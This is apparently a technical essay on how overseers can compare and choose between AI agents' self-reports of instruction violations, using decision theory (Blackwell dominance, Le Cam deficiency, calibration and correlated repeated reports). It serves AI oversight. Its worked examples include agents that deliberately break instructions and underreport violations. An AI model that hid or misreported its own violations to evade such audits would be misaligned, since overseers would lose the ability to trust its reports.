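Unlike dominance, the break-even cost depends on how common violations are. If only 2% of runs contain a violation, report A catches 6 more violations than report B per 1,000 runs but requires 94 more audits, so the break-even cost falls to about 0.064. The overseer with c = 0.08 gained nothing from report B when violations were common, but should now prefer it to report A.

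Report B has the higher raw accuracy, 89.2% to 88.0%. Accuracy counts a missed violation and a false alarm as equally bad, which is right for an overseer whose audit cost c is exactly one half. At c = 0.08, a missed violation is 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Ranking reports by accuracy therefore implicitly assumes a particular audit cost.

### Clearing clean runs and convicting bad ones

Report A is better for clearing runs, since its "no violation" lowers the risk of a violation to 5.3%, compared with 11.2% for report B. Report B is better for confirming violations, since its "violation" raises the risk to 92.6%, compared with 66.7% for report A. Two yes-or-no reports about two states fail to be comparable only when one is better for clearing and the other for confirming.

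Medical symptoms can differ in the same way. De Oliveira and colleagues imagine patients who are equally likely to have Covid or flu. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. The chance of Covid is therefore 17% for a patient without a cough and 83% for a patient without a fever. For a treatment that gains 30 if the patient has Covid and loses 20 if the patient has flu, checking for a cough is worth 8.5 per patient and checking for a fever is worth 6.5. For a treatment that gains 30 for flu and loses 20 for Covid, checking for a fever is better by the same margin.

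Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) give a purer example in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, restated here for agents. One agent admits 90% of its violations and never reports one in a clean run, so an admission proves there was a violation. The other admits every violation but also reports one in 10% of clean runs, so a denial proves the run was clean. If half the runs contain a violation, the two reports carry the same amount of information, and neither is a garbling of the other.

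Admissions that are always true can keep an almost worthless report from being dominated. Suppose an agent admits one violation in a hundred and never makes a false admission. In 1,000 runs it makes two admissions, and the risk of a violation in the other 998 is 19.8%, barely below the 20% risk without the report. Report A still does not dominate this report, because some of report A's admissions are false alarms and no garbling can separate them from the true ones.

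The near-silent agent's report is worth at most 0.0016 per run at any audit cost. It beats report A only at audit costs above 0.66, and by less than 0.001, but this is enough to mean that report A doesn't dominate it. So the lack of a dominating rival is only weak evidence that a report is good.

### Three states: reports can answer different questions

An overseer may need to know both whether there was a violation and whether it was deliberate. Suppose that of 1,000 runs, 800 are clean, 150 are ones in which the agent broke an instruction by mistake, and 50 are ones in which it did so deliberately. One agent reports only whether there was a violation, another reports only whether there was a deliberate violation, and both are always right.

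For the usual decision to audit or release at c = 0.08, the violation report is perfect and worth 0.064 per run. The intent report is worth nothing, because 15.8% of the runs labeled "not deliberate" contain mistakes, so the overseer has to audit every run with that label.

Suppose the overseer must instead decide whether to suspend the agent, and suspension does 0.3 times as much harm as leaving a deliberately disobedient agent at work. The intent report is then worth 0.035. The violation report is worth nothing, because only a quarter of violations are deliberate, below the 0.3 needed to justify suspension. Neither report can be produced by garbling the other, because garbling can't add a distinction that a report lacks. The violation report doesn't distinguish mistakes from deliberate violations, and the intent report doesn't distinguish mistakes from clean runs.

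Noise makes comparison harder still. Suppose a garbling keeps "violation" with probability m₁ and turns "no violation" into "violation" with probability m₀. If the original agent reports "violation" at rate r in some state, the new rate is

m₀ + (m₁ − m₀)r

The garbling therefore shrinks every gap between the rates in different states by the same factor. An agent that reports "violation" in 10% of clean runs, 50% of mistakes and 90% of deliberate violations has two equal gaps, so its report can dominate only yes-or-no reports that also have two equal gaps. Measured rates will almost never meet that condition. With two states there is only one gap, so this problem doesn't arise.

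Longer reports can dominate one another in more ways, but yes-or-no decisions are no longer enough to test whether one does. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) gives an example that fits an overseer with three software modules, exactly one of them faulty. A naming agent identifies the faulty module half of the time and otherwise reports "unsure". An eliminating agent always clears one of the two sound modules, chosen at random. The naming agent's report is at least as valuable as the eliminating agent's in every decision with two options. But suppose the overseer must ship one of the three modules, gaining 1 if it is sound and losing 5 if it is faulty. With the eliminating agent, the overseer ships the cleared module and always gains 1. With the naming agent, the overseer gains 1 half of the time and otherwise must guess, losing 1 on average, so the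 average gain overall is zero.

An evaluator who had tried every possible yes-or-no decision would have missed this. According to Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, testing only yes-or-no decisions is enough if no report's frequencies across the states are a combination of the other reports' frequencies. The naming agent's "unsure" violates this condition because its frequencies are the sum of the other three reports' frequencies.

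### The least report that can replace both

Reports A and B are not comparable, but some reports dominate both. With two states, there is always one such report that all the others dominate, called the least upper bound. Its curve has the shape of a string stretched tight over the top of the curves for A and B. This curve has corners at (0.01, 0.50) and (0.10, 0.80), so it corresponds to an agent with three possible reports.

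| Report | Frequency in clean runs | Frequency in runs with a violation | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Definite violation" | 0.01 | 0.50 | 92.6% |
| "Possible violation" | 0.09 | 0.30 | 45.5% |
| "No violation" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 5.3% |

An overseer who treats "possible" as an admission recovers report A, and one who treats it as a denial recovers report B. The probability after "possible" is 5/11, which equals the break-even cost, so overseers with lower audit costs will treat it as an admission and those with higher costs will treat it as a denial. In the audit problem, the three-way report is worth exactly as much as the better of A and B at every cost.

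There is also a greatest lower bound, the best report that an overseer could produce from either A or B alone. It has a hit rate of 0.53 and a false-alarm rate of 0.066, and its curve follows the lower of the two curves. For two states, the Blackwell order is a lattice, which means that every pair of reports has both bounds.

The least upper bound matters to an overseer who can read both reports but doesn't know how the two agents' mistakes are correlated. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that, with two states, the worst possible correlation makes the pair of reports exactly as valuable as their least upper bound. An overseer who is choosing between auditing and releasing, and who wants a guarantee, can therefore do no better than to follow the report that is better for that choice and ignore the other. The other report would be useful if the overseer knew that the agents' mistakes were independent.

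Bertschinger and Rauh show that the bounds may not exist when there are three or more states. In their example, each of two agents reports either the true state or the next one in a fixed cycle. One agent reports the true state with probability 2/3, and the other with probability 1/3. Each yes-or-no rule based on an agent's report can be plotted as a point in a cube whose three coordinates are the chances of answering yes in the three states. An agent's points fill a solid, and one report dominates another only if its solid contains the other's. The solid for a greatest lower bound would have to be exactly the overlap of the two agents' solids. But that overlap has triangular faces, which a single report's solid cannot have because its faces are always symmetric about their centers. So many reports lie below both agents' reports, but none of them is above all the rest. Least upper bounds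 can also fail to exist for the same reason.

With three states, there may be no smallest improvement that would satisfy everyone. De Oliveira and colleagues note that the worst correlation between two reports then typically depends on the decision.

### More information can be worth less

Mutual information can rank reports that dominance leaves unranked. It is the average amount, in bits, by which a report reduces uncertainty about the state. Garbling never increases it, so a report that dominates another has at least as much. But a report with more mutual information is not always more valuable to an overseer. When 20% of runs contain violations, report A carries 0.275 bits and report B 0.229, yet report B is more valuable for every overseer with an audit cost between 5/11 and 0.926.

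Rauh and colleagues found a more striking case with three states. In a version restated for agents, 37.5% of runs are clean, 37.5% contain a mistake and 25% contain a deliberate violation. Two agents, one detailed and one blurred, both report "violation" in every deliberate case. The detailed agent also reports it in two thirds of the mistakes and none of the clean runs, while the blurred agent reports it in a third of the mistakes and a third of the clean runs. The detailed agent's report carries 0.656 bits of information about the type of run, more than twice the blurred agent's 0.311.

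The overseer must send each run either to an engineer, who can fix a mistake, or to a security team, which can handle a deliberate violation. The gain is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, and a clean run gains 0 either way. With the blurred agent, the overseer sends runs reported as "violation" to security and all others to the engineer, for an average gain of 1/2. With the detailed agent, the best possible average is 3/8. Much of what this agent reveals is whether the run was clean, which doesn't help the overseer choose where to send it. When it reports "violation", a mistake and a deliberate violation are equally likely, so the overseer can only guess.

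The blurred agent is the detailed agent with some of its knowledge removed. It treats clean runs and mistakes as one pool, and reports on each run in the pool as if it had been drawn at random. This is called coarse-graining, and it helps in this decision. Unlike garbling, it blurs the state before the agent reports.

Collecting more reports does not always make one agent's reports better for every decision either. Liu compares an agent that reports "violation" at rates of 20%, 50% and 80% in three states with one whose rates are 40%, 50% and 73.3%. For every ordered pair of states, the 20–50–80 agent provides more evidence per report on average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Mu and colleagues had conjectured that a stronger condition of this kind, which the example also meets, would guarantee dominance given enough independent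 reports. Liu disproved this by showing that dominance fails for this pair at every sample size.

Scores based on the overseer's behavior have a similar weakness. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) compare three rankings of information: by the value of the resulting choices, by how random the choices are and by how confident people are that they chose correctly. In general, agreement between any two of these rankings implies nothing about the third. At c = 0.3, for instance, an overseer with report B takes the right action in 89.2% of runs and has a matching average confidence. With report A, accuracy is only 88.0%, but the expected loss is lower, at 0.112 per run compared with 0.132. Average confidence reflects only how often the overseer is right, while value also depends on the size of the loss from each error. Chambers and colleagues show that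 the confidence and value rankings agree when the payoff depends only on being right.

### Is such an incomplete order any use?

Statisticians have complained for decades that the order leaves pairs of experiments unranked. Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, called the requirement that one experiment be at least as good in every decision problem "too strong to provide a reasonable basis for comparison" and proposed comparing experiments over a narrower class of decisions. Xia calls the order very restrictive, especially with more than two states.

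The complaint is overstated when there are only two states. A yes-or-no report with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f dominates every report whose corner lies between its own curve and the diagonal. That region covers a share h − f of the area above the diagonal, which is 70% for report A. If the corners of two reports were drawn uniformly at random from the whole area above the diagonal, one report would dominate the other in two cases out of three. This is only a rough guide, because real agents' rates are not random and competing models may be similar enough for their curves to cross more often.

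*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares four language models' probability forecasts of weather and Bitcoin prices. It treats one forecaster as at least as good as another if no normalized decision favors the other by more than a small tolerance. This test settled most comparisons even when the tolerance was very small. The result may not carry over to admissions or to questions with more than two answers, because the forecasts were of yes-or-no events and the test assumes that decision makers take the stated probabilities at face value.

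A tolerance lets one report rank above another despite being trivially worse for some decisions, but leaves two reports unranked when each has an important advantage. Report A's Le Cam deficiency, the most anyone could lose by having it instead of the other report, is about 0.001 relative to the near-silent agent's report and about 0.047 relative to report B. A tolerance of 0.002 would therefore rank report A above the near-silent agent's report but correctly leave A and B unranked.

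When two reports still can't be ranked after small differences are ignored, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* defends the lack of a ranking as "the correct conclusion". Its example has two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose probabilities have the same variance. The example can be applied to two agents whose runs contain a violation half of the time. One agent is certain in a third of its runs and states 50% in the rest, while the other always states about 21% or 79%. At an audit cost of 0.25, the sometimes-certain agent's report is worth 0.042 and the other agent's 0.019. At 0.5, they are worth 0.083 and 0.144. At 0.75, the sometimes-certain agent's report is worth more again, by the same margin as at 0.25. Any single score for the two reports would therefore be wrong for overseers with some of these audit costs.

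This reply is convincing when there are two states. If two curves cross, the evaluator learns that any overall ranking depends on the audit cost, and can tell each overseer which side of the break-even point they are on. The reply is less convincing for yes-or-no reports about three or more states. Almost every pair of these reports is incomparable, so the evaluator learns very little from finding that a given pair is. The evaluator also has to show which decisions each report is better for, and by how much. To recommend one agent to everyone, the evaluator needs a further assumption about the overseers or their decisions.

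## Choosing between reports that cannot be ranked

To recommend report A or report B to everyone, an evaluator has to assume something about the people who will use it. The weakest assumption that settles the choice is an upper limit on the audit cost. When 20% of runs contain a violation, report A (hit rate 0.80, false-alarm rate 0.10) is worth at least as much as report B (0.50 and 0.01) if an audit costs no more than 5/11, or about 45%, of the loss from a missed violation. An evaluator who is sure that audits never exceed this limit can therefore recommend A. That assumption is safe for a payments system but poor for a hobby project, where a missed violation may do little more harm than the hour lost to checking.

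Börgers showed that any decision about two states splits into audit-or-release decisions, so the ceiling also works for decisions with more than two options.

### Breaking a decision into thresholds

Take the overseer who can release the work, spot-check it or audit it in full, and suppose that a full audit costs 0.3, while a spot check costs 0.05 but finds only half of the violations. If the probability of a violation is q, the expected losses are q for releasing, 0.05 + 0.5q for spot-checking and 0.3 for a full audit. The overseer therefore switches from releasing to spot-checking at q = 0.1, and from spot-checking to a full audit at q = 0.5. The lowest expected loss is

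L(q) = 0.5 × min(0.1, q) + 0.5 × min(0.5, q)

Each term is half the loss in an ordinary audit problem, one with c = 0.1 and the other with c = 0.5. So in the three-way problem, report A is worth 0.5 × 0.036 + 0.5 × 0.040 = 0.038, and report B is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.046 = 0.023. Report B is worth more at the threshold of 0.5, but A's advantage at 0.1 outweighs this. A is guaranteed to be worth more overall if every threshold is below 5/11, but it can also be worth more when one is above 5/11, as it is here.

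The same method works for any set of actions. The expected loss from each action is a straight line in q, so the lowest loss is a chain of straight pieces whose slope falls wherever the best action changes. The function min(c, q) is the simplest chain of this kind, since its slope falls once, by 1, at c. Adding up the right multiples of it gives

L(q) = a + b·q + Σ w_k × min(c_k, q)

where the c_k are the probabilities at which the overseer changes action and each weight w_k is the fall in slope there. The part a + b·q makes no difference to the comparison, because the average of q over all possible reports equals the prior whichever report the overseer reads. The value of a report in any two-state decision is therefore the weighted sum of its values in audit problems at the costs c_k.

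Computer scientists use the same decomposition for scores. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a V-shaped scoring rule, which pays a forecaster what a two-action decision maker would earn by acting on the forecast. The best expected payoff, graphed against the probability, forms a V with its kink at the threshold. According to *U-Calibration* (2023), any bounded scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a positive combination of V-shaped rules, possibly with a linear term added. Using this result, Hu and Wu find that the worst harm from trusting miscalibrated probabilities in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 is at most twice the worst harm under a V-shaped rule.

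An evaluator can then plot the value of two reports at every threshold on one graph, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and the value on the vertical axis. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls such a graph a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy's work on weather forecasts. Their version plots the loss beyond what an all-knowing decision maker would suffer, so lower curves are better. Plotting value instead flips the curves, so higher ones are better.

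The value curves for reports A and B are both triangles that peak at c = 0.2, the prior. At that point an overseer with no report is indifferent between auditing and releasing, and so has the most to gain from a report. Report A's triangle runs from c = 0.053 to c = 0.667 and peaks at 0.112. Report B's is lower and wider, running from c = 0.112 to c = 0.926 with a peak of 0.078. The curves cross at c = 5/11. Report A's value exceeds report B's by at most 0.045, at c = 0.112, and report B's exceeds report A's by at most 0.028, at c = 0.667.

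Murphy diagrams from real data need more caution. Ehm and colleagues compared two sets of forecasts of US recessions over 186 quarters, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from a statistical model. The survey had the lower loss at every threshold, but the 95% confidence bands excluded equal losses only at low thresholds. In another example, with ten artificial forecasters and 21 events, only three of the 45 pairs had a clear winner at all thresholds. With so few events, some curves may have crossed by chance. Murphy diagrams also score the probabilities as stated, so an evaluator who wants to compare only the information in two reports has to recalibrate them first.

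### Limiting the kind of problem

With three or more states, thresholds no longer lie on a single axis, but the evaluator can still rule out implausible kinds of decision problems. In 1988, Lehmann proposed considering only monotone problems, in which the states and the actions both have a natural order and higher actions become more attractive in higher states. Deciding how closely to review a run is monotone if more serious violations call for more scrutiny.

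*On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (Cheng and Kim, 2024) defines Lehmann's order by a looser kind of garbling. Ordinary garbling adds the same noise in every state, but here the noise may depend on the state, as long as it pushes reports upward more often in lower states. Such noise can only weaken the link between high reports and high states. The definition applies to reports with monotone likelihood ratios, meaning that higher reports are always relatively more likely in higher states.

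The order can rank the sharp and vague agents from Blackwell's 1951 example. Ordinary garbling could not turn the sharp agent's rates of "violation" reports in clean, minor and serious cases (0%, 50% and 100%) into the vague agent's (40%, 50% and 70%), but state-dependent noise can. The noise keeps 70% of the "violation" reports in every state, and turns "no violation" into "violation" 40% of the time in clean cases and 30% of the time in minor ones. The rate in minor cases is then the average of 70% and 30%, which is 50%.

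So the sharp agent is at least as good as the vague agent in every monotone problem. The vague agent was better for deciding whether to send a run to a junior reviewer, but that problem is not monotone, because sending the run is the better choice only in the middle state.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022), in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*, give a quick test for three ordered states. It covers a broader class of decisions called interval-dominance problems. In these, if an action beats every lower action in some range, it still does so when the state rises. The test takes a yes-or-no report whose "yes" becomes relatively more likely as the state rises, and compares it with any other report:

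1. For each possible report, divide its frequency in minor cases by its frequency in clean runs, and its frequency in serious cases by its frequency in minor ones.
2. The yes-or-no report is at least as good in every interval-dominance problem exactly when both of the other report's ratios always lie between those of "yes" and "no".

For the sharp agent, the minor-to-clean ratio is 0.5 after "no violation" and infinite after "violation", and the serious-to-minor ratio is 0 and 2, respectively. The vague agent's minor-to-clean ratios are 0.83 and 1.25, and its serious-to-minor ratios are 0.6 and 1.4. Each pair falls between the sharp agent's two values, so the test ranks the vague agent's report as weaker. The test has no advantage over ordinary garbling if the yes-or-no report does not follow the order of the states, as when an agent flags mistakes but stays silent about both clean runs and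 deliberate violations.

In some decisions, the states have no natural order. Chen (2025), in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid*, compares reports over all decisions with two actions, and shows that the resulting order also covers longer lists of actions if the expected payoff has a single peak along the list at every belief. This order ranks the agent that names the faulty module half of the time above the agent that clears one sound module. It does not cover the decision that favored the clearing agent, which was choosing one of the three modules to ship. If the middle module on the list is probably faulty, shipping either of its neighbors is better, so the expected payoff has two peaks.

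Chen's order also applies to principal–agent problems, in which a principal pays an agent according to a report on what the agent did. A report ranks higher when it lets the principal enforce a wider range of conduct, and each kind at a lower cost. The order ranks reports the same way for screening if penalties are limited. In screening, the principal sets the agent's payment after seeing a late signal about what the agent knew.

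None of this helps with reports A and B, because Lehmann's order and Chen's both coincide with Blackwell's when there are only two states. With more states, they can rank some pairs that Blackwell's cannot, but they lose the simple test of whether adding noise to one report can produce the other, which makes dominance easy to check and explain. An overseer could not add Lehmann's noise to a real report without knowing the state, and Yang and Yang prove that, for Bayesian readers, any weaker order involves a loss of this kind.

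### Weighting the thresholds

An evaluator who can't rule out thresholds can decide how much each one counts. Anyone who publishes a single score for probability forecasts has already done so, perhaps without noticing. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their highest average score when they state the probability they believe. Hu and Wu show that the payoff to someone who acts on a stated probability is a proper score, and that every proper score is the payoff in some decision. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) credits the statistician Leonard Savage with reading such a score as a portfolio of future yes-or-no decisions, held by someone who doesn't yet know which one they will face.

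Three common measures give these results for reports A and B:

| Measure | Weight on audit cost c | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | All at c = 0.5 | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Variance of the probability after the report | Equal at every c | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| Mutual information | Proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)) | 0.275 bits | 0.229 bits |

Raw accuracy is a weighting of this kind only if the best policy at c = 0.5 is to take the report at face value. This is true for reports A and B but not for report D, because most of D's "violation" reports were wrong.

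The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and Ehm and colleagues show that it weights all thresholds equally. For a calibrated forecaster, the improvement in this score over always stating the prior is the variance of the stated probabilities, which is twice the area under the value curve. That area is 0.034 for report A and 0.032 for report B. With the logarithmic score, the corresponding improvement is the mutual information between the report and the outcome. This score gives a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5, which helps report A, although it gives thresholds near 1 the same extra weight.

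Two of the three measures favor report A, but that isn't a good reason to choose it, because none of their weights were based on how bad each kind of error would be for an overseer. A different proper score, with most of its weight above 5/11, would favor B. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes the same situation with two solar flare forecasts. Their curves cross, so which one scores better depends on the scoring rule.

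Weights are easier to defend if they are based on the people who will use the report. Each overseer should be weighted by the number of runs they oversee times the loss from a missed violation. Suppose a missed violation costs a payments company $10,000 and an audit costs $1,000, so c is 0.1. Report A's lead is 0.036, or $360 per run. For a hobbyist who would lose $100 from a missed violation and pays $60 for an audit, c is 0.6 and report B's lead is 0.019, or $1.92 per run. One run at the payments company counts for as much as 187 hobby runs. If each overseer got one vote instead, hobbyists could outvote the payments company and leave it with the report that is worse for it.

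### Limiting the worst shortfall

When nobody can say what the weights should be, the evaluator can still use the Le Cam deficiency to bound the loss from having the wrong report. The deficiency is the smallest error, measured in the worse of the two states, with which a garbling of one report can imitate the other.

Start with report A as the imitator. To match report B's low false-alarm rate, an overseer has to discard some of A's admissions. If they keep a share m, the hit rate becomes 0.80m and the false-alarm rate 0.10m. The targets are 0.50 and 0.01, so the errors are

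0.50 − 0.80m in runs with a violation

0.10m − 0.01 in clean runs

Raising m shrinks the first error and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens at m = 0.51/0.90, or about 0.567. The imitation then has a hit rate of 0.453 and a false-alarm rate of 0.057, each about 0.047 from its target.

Report B needs the opposite treatment, because it admits too little. The overseer keeps all of its admissions and turns a share m of its denials into "violation". The hit rate becomes 0.50 + 0.50m and the false-alarm rate 0.01 + 0.99m. The targets are now 0.80 and 0.10, so the errors are

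0.30 − 0.50m in runs with a violation

0.99m − 0.09 in clean runs

The two values are equal, at about 0.169, when m = 0.39/1.49, or about 0.262. Report B is therefore a much worse substitute for A than A is for B.

If losses range from 0 to 1, these errors are also the most an overseer can lose per run by having the wrong report, which is 0.047 with report A and 0.169 with report B. According to *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016), the limit holds in each state separately, so the overseer doesn't need a prior for this guarantee.

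The overseer who loses the full 0.047 with report A considers both kinds of error equally bad and thinks one run in nine contains a violation. When report A is "violation", the probability that the run contains one is exactly 50%, so the report is useless to this overseer, who does best to treat every run as clean and is right 88.9% of the time. With report B, they would be right 93.6% of the time. The overseer who loses most with report B also considers both errors equally bad, but thinks 66% of runs contain a violation.

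According to *On Experiments* (2025), Le Cam originally aimed to define approximate versions of ideas such as sufficiency. An evaluator can use the deficiency to measure how close an agent's summary of its log comes to being sufficient for the log. A deficiency of 0.01 would mean that no overseer could lose more than 1% of the range of payoffs by reading the summary instead of the log.

Choosing the report with the smaller worst shortfall favors A here, but the method has two weaknesses. It may protect against a decision that no one faces, and it measures every loss as a share of the worst possible one. For a company that stands to lose $10 million, a limit of 0.047 still allows a loss of about $470,000 per run. The limits are tighter if the evaluator uses what they already know. In the audit problem, with violations in 20% of runs, the most an overseer can lose is 0.028 with report A and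 0.045 with report B.

### Collecting more reports

The overseer may not have to rely on one report. When single reports from two sources are not comparable, several independent reports from one source can still dominate the same number from the other, which answers a question Blackwell raised in 1951. Suppose one agent gives a suspicion score between 0 and 1. In clean runs all scores are equally likely, and in runs with a violation the density at score s is 0.5 + s, so high scores are more likely. Another agent reports "violation" in 50% of clean runs and 63% of runs with a violation. One suspicion score does not dominate one yes-or-no report, because treating scores above 0.5 as "violation" gives a hit rate of only 62.5% at the same false-alarm rate. In an equivalent example, Mu and colleagues show that a large enough number of scores dominates the same number of yes-or-no reports.

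Their general test uses the Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how far apart a report's frequencies are in two states:

R_t = (1/(t − 1)) × log Σ_j P_1j^t × P_0j^(1 − t)

P_1j is the frequency of report j in runs with a violation, and P_0j is its frequency in clean runs. The formula applies for every positive t except 1, where a limit replaces it. Apart from some borderline pairs, one source dominates another in large samples exactly when its divergence is higher at every t, both with the formula as written and with the two states swapped.

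Reports A and B fail this test. When t is very large, the divergence depends only on the strongest evidence that a single report can give. "Violation" multiplies the odds of a violation by 50 if it comes from B and by 8 if it comes from A, so B has the larger divergence. With the states swapped, A has the larger divergence, because "no violation" multiplies the odds that the run is clean by 4.5 for A and by about 2 for B. For any number of reports, a string of "violation" reports from B is stronger evidence of a violation than an equally long string from A, so some overseer with a very high audit cost will prefer B.

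However, that overseer's cost has to become more extreme as the number of reports grows. Mu and colleagues contrast their order with an earlier one by Moscarini and Smith, which fixes the decision first and then allows as many reports as that decision requires. Report A ranks higher in the earlier order because, by Chernoff's formula, each further independent report eventually cuts the chance of a wrong decision by about 29% for A and 24% for B. At c = 0.8, a single report from A is worth nothing and one from B is worth 0.014, but two independent reports are worth 0.019 from A and 0.017 from B.

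An overseer can't get independent reports by asking the same agent again. An agent that misread an instruction will probably misread it the next time too. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, and the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote five times on each person's behalf, and Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Five runs were no better than one for the worst-served group.

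A standard formula converts n answers with an average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.906, 30 answers are worth 1.10 independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that this effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, so a thousand answers with a correlation of 0.1 are worth only about ten independent ones. The effective number describes how closely the share of votes settles around its average, which is only a rough guide to what a decision maker gains. If every copy of the model gets a case wrong, adding more copies will not help.

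Varying the prompt or the model reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested whether copies of a model would make less similar errors in competition mathematics if given different reasoning strategies, and concluded that the idea was "intuitive" but "wrong". In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the figure for ten models at 3.51, and finds that neither model family, prompt style nor training seed explains the shared errors.

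These experiments measured estimates, votes and judgments of other texts, so the correlations for self-reports may differ. Until someone measures them, an evaluator comparing agents should treat repeated answers from one agent as little more than a single report.

### A procedure for choosing

An evaluator or overseer with two candidate reports can proceed as follows.

1. Test for dominance. If one report dominates the other, choose it.
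2. If the losses and the violation rate are known, calculate the value of each report and choose the higher.
3. If only a range of audit costs is known, find the break-even cost at the violation rate expected in deployment. If the whole range is on one side of it, choose the report that is better on that side.
4. If there are three or more states, check whether the decisions are monotone or involve only two actions. If so, try Lehmann's order or Chen's.
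5. If the choice is still open, weight the possible decisions by the number of runs and the size of the losses, and compare the weighted values.
6. If nobody can defend a set of weights, find each report's largest shortfall over the decisions that remain possible, and choose the report with the smaller one.

The last step resembles a method suggested in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) for evaluating explanations when the payoffs are unclear. The method is to define a class of decision problems and run a worst-case analysis over a grid of proper scoring rules.

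An overseer who can keep both agents available may not need to choose in advance. Wang studies decision makers who consult one source from a set after learning which decision they face. Such an overseer would use the break-even cost to choose between reports A and B.

Anyone who uses the worst-case step should state the range of decisions along with the recommendation, because a different range can reverse it. If the audit cost c can take any value, the largest shortfall is 0.028 for report A and 0.045 for report B, so A is safer. If the overseer knows that c is between 0.3 and 0.7, A's largest shortfall is still 0.028 but B's falls to 0.020, so B is safer.

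## Uncertainty statements: calibration and refinement

An agent that states a probability can save the overseer a calculation. To act on a plain "violation" or "no violation", the overseer needs the agent's hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the share of runs that contain a violation. If a calibrated agent reports a 30% chance that it broke an instruction, the overseer only has to compare 30% with the audit cost c. But calibrated agents can differ greatly in value, and some miscalibrated agents are worth more than calibrated ones to an overseer who knows how often violations occur at each probability they state.

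Suppose half of all runs contain a violation. One agent (the 10–90 agent) puts the chance of a violation at 10% in half of its runs and 90% in the rest. Another (the 40–60 agent) puts it at 40% in half of its runs and 60% in the rest. Both are calibrated, so violations occur in 10% of the runs where the 10–90 agent writes "10%", in 40% of those where the 40–60 agent writes "40%", and likewise for "90%" and "60%".

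### Refinement

*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) describes a forecaster by how often they state each probability x, written ν(x), and how often the event happens after they state it, written ρ(x). A forecaster is well calibrated if ρ(x) = x for every x they use.

Take two well-calibrated forecasters, P and Q, who forecast the same events. P is at least as refined as Q if some table h turns P's statements into Q's, where h(y|x) is the probability of restating x as y. For every y, the table has to satisfy

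Σ_x h(y|x) ν_P(x) = ν_Q(y)

Σ_x h(y|x) x ν_P(x) = y ν_Q(y)

The first equation makes the restated probabilities turn up as often as Q's do, and the second keeps them calibrated.

An overseer can turn the 10–90 agent into the 40–60 agent by restating "90%" as "60%" with probability 5/8 and as "40%" with probability 3/8, and restating "10%" as "40%" with probability 5/8 and as "60%" with probability 3/8. Of the runs now labeled "60%", five eighths were originally labeled "90%" and three eighths "10%", so violations occur in 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.1 = 60% of them. No such relabeling can turn the 40–60 agent into the 10–90 agent, because mixing groups of runs with violation rates of 40% and 60% can't produce a group with a rate of 90%.

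DeGroot and Fienberg prove that, for well-calibrated forecasters, P is at least as refined as Q exactly when P is sufficient for Q, meaning that Q's report is a garbling of P's. In the proof, p is the overall share of runs with a violation. A calibrated agent states x with frequency x·ν(x)/p in runs with a violation and (1 − x)·ν(x)/(1 − p) in clean runs. Dividing the second equation by p therefore gives the garbling condition for runs with a violation. Subtracting the second equation from the first and dividing by 1 − p gives the condition for clean runs. The table h is the matrix M from Blackwell's theorem, so the 10–90 agent's report is at least as valuable as the 40–60 agent's to every overseer.

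### A test by areas

Evaluators can check whether P is at least as refined as Q without searching for h. Let F(t) be the share of runs in which an agent states a probability of t or less. DeGroot and Fienberg report a theorem from DeGroot's work with Eriksson that P is at least as refined as Q exactly when the area under F from 0 to s is at least as large for P as for Q, for every s between 0 and 1. If the agents use a limited set of probabilities, evaluators only need to compare the areas at those values of s.

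| Area under F from 0 to | 10–90 agent | 40–60 agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The area up to c is the amount an overseer with audit cost c saves per run, compared with auditing everything. At c = 0.4, an overseer with the 10–90 agent releases the half of the runs marked "10%". Each release avoids an audit cost of 0.4 but adds an expected loss of 0.1 from missed violations, so the overseer saves 0.3 per released run, or 0.15 per run overall. With the 40–60 agent, the same overseer saves nothing. The area test therefore compares two agents at every audit cost, which covers every decision about two states.

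Roughly speaking, the more refined agent puts more of its stated probabilities near 0 and 1. This indicates more information only if the agent is calibrated, since any agent can state extreme numbers.

Combining the numbers from two calibrated agents may not give an overseer a more refined report that is still calibrated. Picking one number at random preserves calibration, but the result is no more refined than the better agent's reports. Averaging can ruin calibration. Suppose one agent always knows the truth and writes "0%" or "100%", while the other always writes "50%". Their average is "25%" or "75%", but violations never occur after "25%" and always occur after "75%", so the averages are badly miscalibrated even though they separate the runs perfectly.

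### Good information with bad numbers

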